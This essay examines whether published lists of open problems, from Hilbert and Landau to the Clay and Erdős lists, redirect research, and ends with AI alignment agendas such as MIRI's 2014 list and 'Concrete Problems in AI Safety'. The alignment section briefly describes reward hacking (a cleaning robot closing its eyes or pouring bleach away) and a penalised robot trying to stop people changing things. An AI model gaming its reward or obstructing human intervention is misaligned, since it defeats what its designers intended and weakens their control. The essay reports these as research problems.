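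Stephen Smale, a Fields medalist, published his 18 problems in 1998, after Vladimir Arnold had asked several mathematicians, on behalf of the International Mathematical Union, to suggest problems for the next century. Smale had Hilbert's example in mind. His list and the Clay Institute's, which appeared two years later with prize money, both include the Riemann hypothesis, the Poincaré conjecture, P versus NP and Navier–Stokes, so nobody can separate the two lists' effects on those four. Smale's seventeenth problem is a better test of his list's influence. It asks for an algorithm that finds approximate solutions to systems of polynomial equations quickly on average, a question that grew out of his research with Michael Shub. Carlos Beltrán and Luis Miguel Pardo found an algorithm that relies on random choices and put "Smale's 17th problem" in the title of their paper. Pierre Lairez later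 removed the need for randomness.

In 2007 DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced 23 mathematical challenges, the same number as Hilbert's. They included the Riemann hypothesis but also calls for a mathematical theory of the brain and for the fundamental laws of biology. The agency invited researchers to apply for grants, which paid for attempts rather than solutions. No mathematician seems to be known for meeting one of the challenges, though the grants may still have influenced what researchers worked on.

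| List | List-maker's standing | Precision | Methods available at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landau, 1912 | Leading number theorist | High | Very few | All four still open after a century |
| Thurston, 1982 | Leader of the field in question | Mostly high | New, and partly his own | 22 of 24 resolved within 30 years |
| Smale, 1998 | Fields medallist | Mixed | Varied | Several solved, including one also on the Clay list |
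| DARPA, 2007 | Funding agency | Often low | Varied | No solution widely credited to the list |

The difference between Landau and Thurston was timing. Thurston posed his questions when he and others had just developed methods that could answer many of them, while Landau chose his because no such methods existed. Both were leading figures in their subjects, so prestige can't explain the difference, and neither can precision, since Landau's questions are about as precise as any in mathematics. DARPA lacked both prestige among mathematicians and precise questions, so we can't tell from its case which of the two mattered more.

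Thurston's success also counts against certification as a complete explanation. In the paper, he vouched for problems, but he also introduced readers to questions about three-dimensional shapes that many of them would not have thought of themselves. The geometrization conjecture tied these questions together, much as Weil's conjectures did in algebraic geometry.

### The Wolfskehl Prize

Gasarch suggests that nobody today has Hilbert's stature, so money seems to be the only way to get problems noticed. The prize for proving Fermat's Last Theorem offers a long test of this. Paul Wolfskehl, a wealthy German with a passion for mathematics, died in 1906 and left 100,000 marks for a proof. The Göttingen Academy of Sciences announced the prize on 27 June 1908. More than 620 people claimed to have a proof within a year, according to Times Higher Education, but none of them did.

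The money attracted many people, but few were professional number theorists, who had largely abandoned the theorem by the 1970s, more than sixty years after the prize was first offered. Members of the academy had to interrupt their own research to read the entries.

Even the amateurs were not working only for money. Wiles completed his proof in 1995, but the academy waited two years to give him the prize. *The Wolfskehl Prize*, the Daily Telegraph's account of the ceremony, says that one or two letters a week were still arriving. Some of the writers may have hoped for the money, but others wanted to find the simple proof that Fermat claimed to have had, which no prize covered. The prize had also lost most of its value by then. MacTutor puts the original sum at about a million pounds in today's money, while Wiles received about 75,000 Deutschmarks, then worth roughly $44,000.

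The prize fund for Fermat's theorem did more for mathematics while the prize was unclaimed. Rowe (2018), in *Poincaré Week in Göttingen, 22–28 April 1909*, explains that the academy used the interest to bring famous mathematicians to Göttingen to lecture. Hilbert joked that he had not proved the theorem only because he did not want to kill the goose that laid the golden eggs.

Wiles's accounts differ on how much the prize influenced him. In his speech at the ceremony, he said that he had heard about both the theorem and the prize when he was ten. In an autobiographical note for the Shaw Prize, he recalls only finding E. T. Bell's book on the theorem in his local library and being captivated by the three-hundred-year-old question. He had an obvious reason to mention the prize when accepting it, so the note is probably the better guide to what mattered to him. An extract on the web page *Wolfskehl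 Prize* claims that the story of the prize brought the theorem to his attention, and that Landon Clay hoped to do the same for the Riemann hypothesis. If the prize influenced Wiles, it did so as part of a good story. Perelman refused his million dollars and Erdős's winners framed their cheques, so money seems to have mattered to successful solvers mainly as a sign of how hard the problem was.

### Fame, depth and Wiles

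A simpler explanation for why good mathematicians solve famous problems is that the problems are deep. An expert list-maker and an expert solver may each recognise this, in which case the list adds nothing. To separate this explanation from prestige, one would want a problem that was famous without seeming deep, such as Fermat's Last Theorem before 1986.

In NOVA's documentary *The Proof* (1997), the number theorist Peter Sarnak says that Fermat's Last Theorem by itself was on the outskirts of the subject and implied nothing profound that anybody knew of. John Coates, who supervised Andrew Wiles's doctorate at Cambridge, steered him away from it and towards cubic curves. The theorem had been famous for three centuries and had carried a large prize, but a student still could not defend working on it.

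That changed when Ribet linked Fermat's Last Theorem to the modularity conjecture. In the NOVA interview *Solving Fermat*, Wiles says his childhood dream was now "a respectable thing to work on", because any results he proved about modularity would be worthwhile even if he never proved Fermat's theorem. He defines a good mathematical problem by the mathematics it generates. This suggests that professionals need some prospect of useful partial results before they will commit years to a problem, and that fame doesn't provide that prospect.

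But depth does not fully explain Wiles's choice either, since other number theorists knew as much as he did about the new link. Ribet says in the documentary that he thought the conjecture completely inaccessible and did not try to prove it. Coates doubted that he would live to see a proof. Wiles differed from them partly in his boyhood attachment to Fermat's theorem. The theorem's fame is probably why he took the problem on once it had become respectable. However, he is only one person, and we know his story because he succeeded.

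Researchers need partial results that are rewarding, which may also explain why the Clay list did not attract enough people to finish Balaban's work on Yang–Mills theory. The institute could honour a complete solution, but it could not make the long intermediate steps rewarding.

### What recruitment costs

If a list attracts researchers to its problems, it draws them away from other work. Ruitenburg observes that mathematicians tend to give all the credit for a solution to whoever completes the final major step, and that some recipients are embarrassed by how much they get. This practice encourages too many people to pursue the same problem.

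Suppose that anyone who works on a certain listed problem for five years has a 20% chance of solving it, and that nine people are already trying independently. Together they have an 87% chance of success, and a tenth person would raise this to 89%. If that person instead took up an equally hard unlisted problem that nobody is working on, its chance of being solved would rise from zero to 20%. Joining the other nine would be better for mathematics only if the listed problem were more than seven times as valuable. It would be better for the tenth person if solving the listed problem brought a little more than twice the honour, because they would have about a 9% chance of solving it first. These numbers are invented, and people who share ideas may do better together than this suggests, but the incentive to join a crowded problem exists whenever the first solver takes most of the credit.

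A problem's fame can also discourage people from sharing ideas. Wiles worked in secret for seven years because, he says, talking about Fermat's theorem attracted so much interest that he couldn't concentrate. Ribet knew of nobody else who had worked for so long without telling colleagues about their progress. Colleagues might have helped Wiles finish sooner, and nobody else could build on his partial results while he kept them secret.

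Honouring a mistaken solution can also do harm. Gray mentions that Russian mathematicians found flaws in the original solutions of two Hilbert problems. One was the twenty-first, which is about constructing differential equations whose solutions change in a prescribed way around certain points. Josip Plemelj published a solution in 1908 that most mathematicians accepted until Andrei Bolibrukh found a counterexample in 1989. People had little reason to look for one while they believed that Plemelj had already earned the credit.

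A list takes nobody away from unlisted questions if the people it recruits would not otherwise have become mathematicians. Wiles said that Fermat's theorem had drawn "a lot of us into mathematics", and Jaffe hoped that the Millennium problems would inspire young students in the same way. Anyone who came to the subject because of a famous problem and then worked on something else, as Wiles did for more than a decade, added to the number of people working on unlisted questions.

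## Measuring whether a list caused later research

To find out whether famous problems bring new people into mathematics or only draw existing mathematicians away from other questions, researchers can count citations of a list, collect solvers' recollections, compare the number of papers before and after the list appeared, compare listed problems with similar unlisted ones, or measure how long problems stay open. All of these methods can mislead, though comparing listed and unlisted problems is usually the least misleading.

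### Citations and recollections

Mathematicians often cite Hilbert's paper as a courtesy, usually in an opening paragraph about why their result matters, which they may write years after choosing the problem. Some papers with Hilbert's sixth or tenth problem in the title take little more than the name from him, so counting them would overstate his influence. Counts can also understate it, because a student whose supervisor took a question from the list may never cite the list. Dates help more than totals, because a letter or grant application that mentions the list before its author has published anything on the problem is evidence of why the author chose it.

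Hindsight can distort solvers' recollections. Both explanations for Szemerédi's interest in arithmetic progressions come from accounts given decades later, and Wiles's accounts of the Wolfskehl Prize differ. Records from the time, such as Perelman's 1996 letter to Hamilton, are more reliable. Even an honest solver can explain only their own choice of problem. Bernstein could have said why he took up the nineteenth problem, but not who else would have solved it, or when, if he had not.

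### Papers before and after

The fact that somebody won a prize is weak evidence that the prize worked, as the economist Williams explains in *Innovation inducement prizes*. Sponsors have awarded all but a handful of the roughly 200 inducement prizes on a list compiled by the consulting firm McKinsey. One of her examples is the Archon X Prize, which offered $10 million for a fast and accurate way to sequence human genomes. Several firms were already investing in better sequencing when the sponsors announced the prize, and the sponsors may have chosen that technology because they, like the firms, expected it to succeed. The same difficulty arises when a list-maker picks problems that are ready to be solved.

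Williams adds that many prizes probably just make an invention arrive sooner. New vaccines have often reached poor countries 10 to 15 years after rich ones, and shortening that delay even slightly saves lives. The value of having a theorem a few years earlier is much harder to estimate.

Comparing the number of papers or solutions before and after a list appears is also misleading because mathematics keeps growing. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, collected 144 conjectures from a list on Wikipedia and fitted growth curves to them for 1850 to 2000. Their curve for the running total of solved conjectures rises by about 3.5% a year. At that rate, mathematicians would solve about twice as many conjectures in the twenty years after any date as in the twenty years before it. A list published on that date would seem to have doubled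 the rate of solutions even if it had no effect.

### A worked example

Researchers usually correct for this by subtracting the growth that would have happened without the list, which they estimate from similar problems that were not on it. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Papers a year before the list | Papers a year after | Change |
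|---|---|---|---|
| Listed problems | 10 | 25 | +15 |
| Matched unlisted problems | 10 | 20 | +10 |

The number of papers published each year rose by 15 on the listed problems and by 10 on the unlisted problems, a rise the list did not cause. The estimated effect of the list is therefore 15 − 10 = 5 extra papers a year. A before-and-after count of papers on the listed problems alone would give an estimate of 15.

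This estimate assumes that the two groups would have grown equally without the list. Nobody can check that directly, but one can check whether they grew equally before the list appeared. Suppose that five years earlier, the listed problems attracted 6 papers a year and the unlisted ones 8, and that both had reached 10 by the time the list appeared. The listed problems had then gained 4 papers a year and the unlisted ones only 2. If that difference of 2 had been repeated over the next five years, the listed problems would have reached 22 papers a year without the list, and its effect would be 3 instead of 5. This check matters a great deal for problem lists because a list-maker with good judgement will often choose questions that are just becoming popular.

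The comparison also depends on how many papers each group starts with. Suppose the listed problems go from 10 papers a year to 25, while the unlisted ones go from 20 to 40. If growth adds the same number of papers to both groups, the listed problems should have gained 20 but gained only 15, so the list seems to have reduced work on them. If growth multiplies both groups' papers by the same factor, the listed problems should have doubled to 20, so the list has added 5. The same data can therefore support opposite conclusions unless the two groups start from similar levels.

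The list could also produce the gap of 5 by moving 2.5 papers a year from unlisted problems to listed ones, with no increase in the total number of mathematics papers. If the authors came from a distant field instead, the estimate would be right for the listed problems but would not show what the other field had lost. To find out where the extra papers came from, researchers have to track the authors as well as count the papers.

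### Topics that win a prize

Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, made this kind of comparison for scientific prizes. They linked 405 prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, to 11,539 topics on which the winners had each published at least ten papers. They matched each prizewinning topic with five others in the same discipline that had not won a prize. The matched topics had grown at statistically indistinguishable rates in each of the ten years before the prize, on six measures that included papers, citations and new entrants.

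Ten years after the prize, the winning topics were producing 40% more papers and receiving 33% more citations than the matched topics. They also attracted 37% more newcomers and 47% more of the discipline's most-cited scientists. But only 60% of the winning topics outgrew their matches.

These data also show that a simple before-and-after count can greatly overstate a prize's effect. On the logarithmic scale that Jin and colleagues use for growth, the winning topics produced about 128% more papers in the decade after the prize than in the decade before it, but the matched topics, which had won nothing, produced about 84% more. Over the whole decade, the prize can account for at most a gap of about 24% between the two groups.

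Jin and colleagues describe the relationship as non-causal, and they are right to be cautious. A jury may know about a breakthrough before publication counts reflect it, in which case the topic would have grown anyway. Growth was largest when prizes honoured recent work, which fits this explanation and a real effect of the prize equally well. They did rule out extra grants as the cause of growth in a subset of 2,853 topics funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where funding stayed flat after the prize.

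About 46% of the newcomers were beginners, who might otherwise have started on another topic. The rest had already published on other topics. Jin and colleagues used those earlier topics to measure how varied the newcomers were, but did not measure what the topics lost.

The 40% figure is probably too high for a list of hard open questions, because newcomers to a prizewinning topic find a method that already works, unlike people who took up Landau's four problems in 1912. The finding about money may apply better to problem lists. Prizes with money attached were associated with only about 2% more growth in citations, compared with 5% for prizes confined to one discipline. Reputation within a field seems to have mattered more than cash, as it did for Erdős's cheques.

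### Prizes announced in advance

Inducement prizes are closer to problem lists, because sponsors announce them before anybody has a solution. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, studied the annual farm machinery competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held from 1839 to 1939. The society normally published the categories and prizes a year ahead. Inventors entered 15,032 machines and implements, and the society made 1,986 awards.

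The society usually chose categories that it thought needed improvement, so its choices could have followed trends in invention. But between 1856 and 1872 it rotated its prizes through three groups of machinery in a fixed three-year cycle, which trends in invention were unlikely to match. If plough patents rose in the years when ploughs were due for prizes, for example, the prizes are the most likely cause.

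In the rotation years, a gold medal was associated with 12–16% more patents in its category. The increase was larger, at 23%, for patents whose owners later paid to renew them, a sign of quality. That estimate weakened when Brunt and colleagues controlled for prize money. Doubling the prize money raised patenting by less than 1%. Over the whole century, they found no statistically significant effect on patents.

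The estimates for the other years were close to zero, which is a problem for Brunt and colleagues because those estimates should have been too high if the society had favoured fashionable categories. Brunt and colleagues suggest that longer notice made the rotating prizes more effective, and that prizes may have mattered less as communications improved. Either could be true, but the evidence for an effect comes from 17 years of data.

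They also asked whether the prizes merely drew inventors away from other categories. Of the 705 people who entered competitions during the rotation years, 454 entered more than once, and 95 of those switched categories. Upcoming prizes did not significantly change the odds of switching. Patents also rose in the prize categories among inventors who never entered a competition. This is the most careful test of displacement in these studies, but the sample was small, so it could have missed a modest effect. Inventors might also have delayed their patents until a prize year, or patented machines only because they were going to show them in public. The second possibility resembles the naming effect of a list, which changes the records more than the work.

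The society's prize money covered on average about a third of the sale price of a single winning machine, so winners mostly gained the society's approval, which they could advertise. Publicity also seems to have mattered after the Crystal Palace Exhibition of 1851, when US patenting rose by 40% in the prizewinning technologies relative to other exhibits. Both findings fit the idea that lists work by certifying problems. However, *Inventing prizes* concludes that administered rewards for inventors had several disadvantages in design and practice, some perhaps unavoidable. Farm machinery also differs from mathematics because inventors could often improve a reaper within a year, and judges could test it in a field. The farm machinery study is therefore better evidence about questions within reach, like those Thurston posed, than about the Riemann hypothesis.

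### What it costs to change subject

Whether a list can redirect researchers depends partly on how easily they can change topics. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, studied competitions in which NIH set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic NIH had chosen. Both differences faded after four to five years.

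Myers used scientists' decisions about which competitions to enter to estimate that they would want about $4 million to take on a project 30% different from their earlier work. According to the American Economic Association, a topic's similarity to a scientist's past research influenced these decisions much more than the money on offer. The estimate depends on how one measures a change of direction. An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost of a change of one standard deviation at an extra $1 million a year. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020), the published article, adds that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for their extra cost.

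Researchers' careers also suffer when they move away from their previous work. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how far researchers had moved, using millions of papers and patents. The impact of the new work fell steeply the further they moved.

Myers's dollar figures do not carry over to mathematics, because they are for research budgets. In biomedicine these pay for staff and equipment, whereas a number theorist can start on a new problem with little more than time. The figures also can't be compared with the Clay Institute's million dollars, which goes only to somebody who succeeds. But the general lesson probably holds, because mathematicians also have to learn a new field's methods. If so, lists should mostly attract students, who have no earlier work to leave, and specialists in neighbouring fields. The solvers of Hilbert's problems fit this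 prediction to some extent, since Dehn, Bernstein, Bieberbach and Matiyasevich were all in their twenties. This is weak support, because many mathematicians do important work at that age on problems that are not on any list.

### How long conjectures last

A list that speeds up research should shorten the time its problems stay open, so measuring its effect requires knowing how long conjectures normally stay open. Averaging the waiting times of solved problems tends to underestimate this, because it leaves out the problems still open, which tend to be the slow ones. In 2010 the magazine *New Scientist* used 18 solved problems to estimate a 50% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024.

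Statisticians account for unsolved problems by estimating the share still open each time one is solved. Suppose mathematicians solved one conjecture after 10 years and another after 30, while two more remain open after 20 and 40 years. At year 10, three of the four, or 75%, are still open. Just before year 30, only two conjectures are still open and under observation. Mathematicians then solve one of them, which halves the estimated share still open to 37.5%. The two solved conjectures took only 20 years on average, but that average leaves out the open ones, and more than a third of conjectures are probably still open after 30 years.

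Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, applied this method to conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found that half were still open after about 117 years. Hisano and Sornette used a different method on their 144 conjectures, 60 of which had been solved by January 2012. They estimated that mathematicians solve about 1% of the open ones each year. At that rate, conjectures would take 100 years to solve on average, but half would be solved within about 69 years, because the few that last for centuries raise the average. Their model implied a 41% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024, but it was still open then.

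Bergal's rate implies that mathematicians should have solved about 53% of any group of problems open in 1900 by 2026, and Hisano and Sornette's rate implies about 72%. Both figures assume that a problem's chance of being solved each year doesn't depend on how long it has been open. Counts of how many of Hilbert's problems have been solved run from 30% to 80%, so his list did worse than these rates predict, about as well, or better, depending on the count.

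The normal rates at which conjectures are solved are uncertain. Bergal points out that people may remember old conjectures better if they have been solved, and that especially hard conjectures may be more notable. Hisano and Sornette think the record is missing many conjectures that were solved within a few decades, and conclude that the data are too sparse and changeable to support firm conclusions. Wikipedia's conjectures are also famous, some of them because Hilbert listed them, so they are a poor guide to what would have happened without a list.

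Recorded solution dates can be wrong too, because some solutions are forgotten. Scientific American reported that most of the help language models had given on Erdős problems was a kind of improved literature search. Such searches turn up forgotten answers, which are probably more common for obscure problems than for listed ones. If so, historians will think unlisted problems stayed open longer than they did, which makes lists look more effective than they are.

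### A study of listed and nearly listed problems

Corry's count of Göttingen dissertations and Willems's count of changes on the Erdős website both bear directly on problem lists, but neither includes a comparison group. The best group would be problems that a list-maker seriously considered and then left out. The Clay Institute may have such a group, since its board members wrote down candidates in 1999 that they did not choose. If those lists survive, they contain questions that the same experts, at the same time, thought important, difficult and unsolved. Comparing them with the seven chosen problems would resemble Myers's comparison of equally good proposals with different chances of funding.

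For each problem, the researchers would collect papers, preprints and doctoral theses from 1990 to 2024, stopping before AI companies began running their models through whole lists. They would remove each paper's title and introduction, so that old work with a new label would not look like new work. Readers who did not know which problems the institute had chosen would then decide whether the paper tried to make progress on one of the problems in the study. The researchers would check that the chosen and rejected problems had attracted similar numbers of papers and newcomers in each year before 2000. They would stop counting once somebody solved a problem, because a proof like Perelman's sets off its own surge of papers. They would also record what every newcomer had worked on in the previous five years, and whether work on that subject then declined.

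If papers on the chosen problems rose faster but mostly came from the same specialists, the list made those specialists work harder. A rise in newcomers would be evidence that the list had recruited researchers, and their earlier papers would show which subjects they had left. Whether the list had misdirected them would still be a matter of judgement.

The Clay list's seven problems are too few for a precise estimate. Suppose that the growth in papers varies between problems with a standard deviation of 20 a year, and that each listed problem has five matches. The estimate would then have a standard error of about 8 papers a year, too large to detect an effect of 5. Adding the lists of Hilbert, Thurston and Smale would give fewer than 70 distinct problems and reduce the error to about 2.7. But those lists lack good records of rejected candidates, so the researchers would have to match their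 problems by field and earlier growth instead.

Williams recommends small field experiments for prizes, and the Erdős website could run one for problem lists. Bloom could choose half of its 645 unresolved problems at random and feature them on the front page for a year. At the recent pace of about 13 status changes a month, mathematicians and AI systems would settle about a quarter of the problems that year, so the experiment could detect a rise from about 24% to 31%, but not a much smaller one. Bloom would have to separate new proofs from rediscovered ones. He could also feature a tenth of the problems in one year and half in the next, to see whether the total number of solutions rises or people just move between problems. The experiment would separate the effect of listing a problem from the effect of how the list-maker chose it, but it would not reproduce Hilbert's standing.

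## Open-problem lists in AI alignment

AI alignment researchers have published lists of open problems since the mid-2010s, so most of the people who made a list, or took a problem from one, could still describe what happened. Hardly anybody has asked them systematically. The evidence is mostly remarks by the list-makers and a few bibliometric studies, which count publications and trace the links between them.

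### MIRI's agenda of 2014

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, released one of the first lists on 23 December 2014 (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). The list is now titled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. In it, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked what people could do in advance to make sure that a machine smarter than they are would reliably pursue beneficial goals.

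Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that mattered specifically for alignment, that were open to immediate progress, that AI researchers would not solve in the normal course of their work, and that people could not safely leave to AI systems. They left out program verification, the mathematical checking of software, because an active community was already working on it, though they considered it "absolutely crucial". Unlike the Clay Institute's board, MIRI was deliberately trying to redirect researchers to neglected questions.

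The agenda has six topics. Four are about reasoning: how an agent can model a world it is part of, how it should make decisions, how it should treat claims it lacks time to prove or refute, and how it can trust agents more intelligent than itself. The other two are how to design systems that tolerate their programmers' mistakes and how to teach a machine what to value.

One problem in the first topic, naturalized induction, starts from work by Ray Solomonoff. In 1964 he described an ideal predictor that receives one bit at a time from an outside world, which could be any computer program. The predictor favours simple programs and is scored on how well it predicts the next bit. But a real AI system runs on hardware inside the world it is trying to predict, so it isn't separate from that world as Solomonoff's predictor is. Soares and Fallenstein asked which worlds such a system should consider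 possible, which of them should count as simple, and how to score its predictions.

MIRI's agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, compares the work it proposes with the early theory of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. Nobody could build that player, but it showed what practical chess programs were approximating. MIRI wanted a similar description of general intelligence. It published the agenda with a set of supporting papers and an annotated bibliography. On the agenda's web page, MIRI says it hopes the open problems will guide researchers who are eager to do early work on alignment.

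### The five problems of 2016

The best-known list, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), appeared in June 2016 and described five ways a machine learning system could cause an accident. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Olah (2016) wrote in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". The authors wanted problems that were ready for experiments, and illustrated all five with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

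Dario Amodei, the paper's first author, gave his own reasons two months later in *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), an interview published by the Future of Life Institute. He had found a fair amount of work on each kind of failure, but it was scattered across largely unrelated parts of the literature. He wanted to gather it in one place and say what researchers should do next. The paper was therefore partly a review, and its authors acknowledged that some of the five problems had much longer histories than others.

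Safe exploration was the most studied of the five. Many learning systems have to try unfamiliar actions to find out what works, and some of those actions are dangerous. The cleaning robot, for example, might try sticking a wet mop into an electrical socket. Two thorough reviews of the subject already existed, and Amodei said this part of the paper mainly summarized earlier work. The paper's new suggestion was to build a varied set of artificial environments where a system that explored carelessly would be harmed but a more capable one could predict the danger. OpenAI released a benchmark of this kind in 2019, with Amodei among its authors.

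Distributional shift also had a large literature. It occurs when a system meets data unlike the data it learned from. For example, speech recognisers trained on clean recordings perform badly on noisy ones, and often assign high confidence to their mistakes. Statisticians and econometricians had studied versions of this problem for decades. Machine learning researchers were already developing some methods for it before the list appeared, including a 2014 technique, cited in the list, that hides from a model which data set an example comes from.

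Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when checking its work properly is too expensive to do often. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, without asking about every object. The paper suggested showing a learning system its reward only some of the time, perhaps in a random 10% of attempts, and testing whether it could learn almost as fast as one that always saw it. It proposed then trying the same with Atari video games. Other researchers had trained systems on small amounts of human feedback by 2014, and much of the paper's discussion came from an informal essay by a coauthor.

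Of the problems listed in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), scalable oversight has the most direct follow-up. In 2017 Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who both helped write the list, worked with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind to train systems on Atari games and simulated robots. The systems learned from people who compared pairs of short video clips, rather than from a score, and these people saw less than 1% of what the systems did. OpenAI later used the method to make language models follow instructions. But Christiano had been writing about AI control since 2015, so he might have done this work even without the list.

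Researchers had done less work on the remaining two problems. A side effect is harm that a system does because its goal leaves something out. If a robot is rewarded only for moving a box, it may knock over a vase in the way. Researchers had discussed "low impact" agents informally since about 2012. One remedy is to penalise any change to the surroundings, but a robot trained that way would also try to stop people from changing things. Another is to penalise only differences from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is not safe for a robot that is already carrying a heavy box.

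Victoria Krakovna, whom the authors thanked for her feedback, later developed penalties of this kind at DeepMind. The list plausibly influenced her choice of problem, but it did not bring her into the field, since she had already co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014.

Reward hacking happens when a system earns its reward without doing what the designer intended. A robot that earns points for seeing no mess could close its eyes, and one that earns points for using cleaning supplies could pour bleach down the drain. Researchers had studied the problem mostly in theory, but they also had a famous example from 2002. An evolutionary algorithm meant to design an oscillating circuit instead turned the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. MIRI's agenda uses the same example, so the two lists described some of the same dangers in different terms. Amodei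 and colleagues added a catalogue of causes and possible remedies, and proposed experiments to provoke the behaviour.

For safe exploration and distributional shift, the list mostly named work that was already under way. It had more potential to redirect researchers to side effects and reward hacking, but nobody seems to have counted how many took up those problems.

### What its authors and critics say it did

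Amodei told Conn's listeners that the reaction to the paper had been more positive than he expected. Even Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had publicly criticised worries about long-term AI risk, told a journalist that these were "the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought critics like Etzioni had found the subject too vague to work on, and that the paper posed problems "where you can actually sit down and write a paper". He said that since he had joined OpenAI, a number of people, including newcomers and established machine learning researchers, had told him they wanted to work on these topics.

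That is the most direct evidence that the list attracted anybody, but it is weak. Amodei was judging his own paper only two months after publication. He had also just moved to a well-funded new laboratory with an interest in safety, and some of these people may have wanted to work there regardless of the paper. He did not say what they went on to do.

The paper may have done more to make the subject respectable. The blog post *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) reports his view that researchers can pursue the most valuable safety work in the same way as any other machine learning research. If young researchers believed this, they could choose a safety problem without risking their careers, much as Wiles could work on Fermat's theorem once it was linked to a problem that number theorists respected. But some work on the listed problems cannot have been a response to the paper. OpenAI's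 *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), published with the paper, mentions that people were already building some of the problems into OpenAI Gym, the company's software for testing learning systems.

The most detailed criticism is that the list directed attention to the wrong causes of accidents. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five problems with real failures. For safe exploration, they chose the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's software failed to identify her as she crossed the road, and the test driver was looking at a phone. Managers could review recordings of their drivers but "rarely did so", and the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

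Raji and Dobbe used IBM's Watson to illustrate the problem of scalable oversight. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version meant to advise doctors. Privacy laws kept the developers from using patient records, so they relied on guidelines and journal articles. In 2018 the US regulator approved a new kind of cancer drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. Raji and Dobbe conclude that failures like these arise from engineering practice, institutions and the balance of power between people, and seldom from a technical fault alone. Dobbe (2025) made a similar criticism of the International AI Safety Report in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*.

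These cases show that a better algorithm would not have been enough, which matters to anyone who treats the five problems as a complete account of AI safety. But Raji and Dobbe picked each case to match a problem on the list, so the cases don't show how often accidents have organisational causes. Amodei and colleagues had also limited their list to accidents arising from the design of machine learning systems, and they named fairness, privacy and abuse as separate subjects that deserved work. Raji and Dobbe don't identify any researchers who gave up work on safety practices for the list, and without such evidence they can't show that it misdirected people.

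### Why MIRI's list drew fewer outsiders

MIRI's agenda seems to have attracted far fewer people from outside its own circle, although nobody has published a count of either group. The best-known answer to any of its questions, a 2016 method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, came from MIRI's own researchers.

Critics offered two main explanations. One was that the agenda had too little to do with the systems people were building. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 that MIRI had studied some of the same issues as they had, but at a "more philosophical level" and without much application to modern machine learning. A commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubted that anybody could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed, and argued that the two would have to evolve together. He had found even a primitive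 prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

The other explanation was about who posed the problems. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compares their suspicion to how you feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion." An academic who worked on one of MIRI's problems would have had to justify the choice to such colleagues, while one who worked on a 2016 problem could point to Google's involvement.

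Soares and Fallenstein answered the first criticism for MIRI. They accepted that practice has come before theory in many fields, but argued that some of the theory has to come first where mistakes could cost lives. They also looked for problems that others were neglecting, so a small readership was partly a result of their method, and a low number of recruits does not show that they chose badly. This defence is reasonable, but it would also apply to a list of unimportant problems, so MIRI would still need other evidence that the neglected questions were worth answering.

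MIRI also tried another approach in Taylor et al. (2016), which set out eight research areas for aligning advanced machine learning systems and noted that many were "already seeing interest" from the wider machine learning community. This was nearly the opposite of the 2014 test, which counted existing interest against a topic.

*Concrete Problems* had authors at prestigious companies, experiments that a graduate student could run with existing software, and a subject that was growing quickly. MIRI's agenda had none of these, so comparing the two lists does not show which difference mattered. MIRI's agenda was short of available methods, like Landau's four problems about primes, and lacked prestige among the people it needed to persuade, like DARPA's challenges.

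### Later lists

The lists have since grown longer, and more people have made them. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Schulman and Steinhardt had also worked on the 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The 2021 paper covers four areas: making systems withstand unusual events and attacks, monitoring them, aligning them with human values, and using machine learning to reduce dangers in the systems' surroundings, such as weak computer security.

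The post *Embedding safety in ML development* illustrates how a list can be influential without setting anybody's agenda. It credits *Unsolved Problems* for many of its ideas and reframes them for people who develop machine learning systems. This is good evidence that somebody read the paper and passed on its ideas, which is different from taking up one of the problems and running an experiment.

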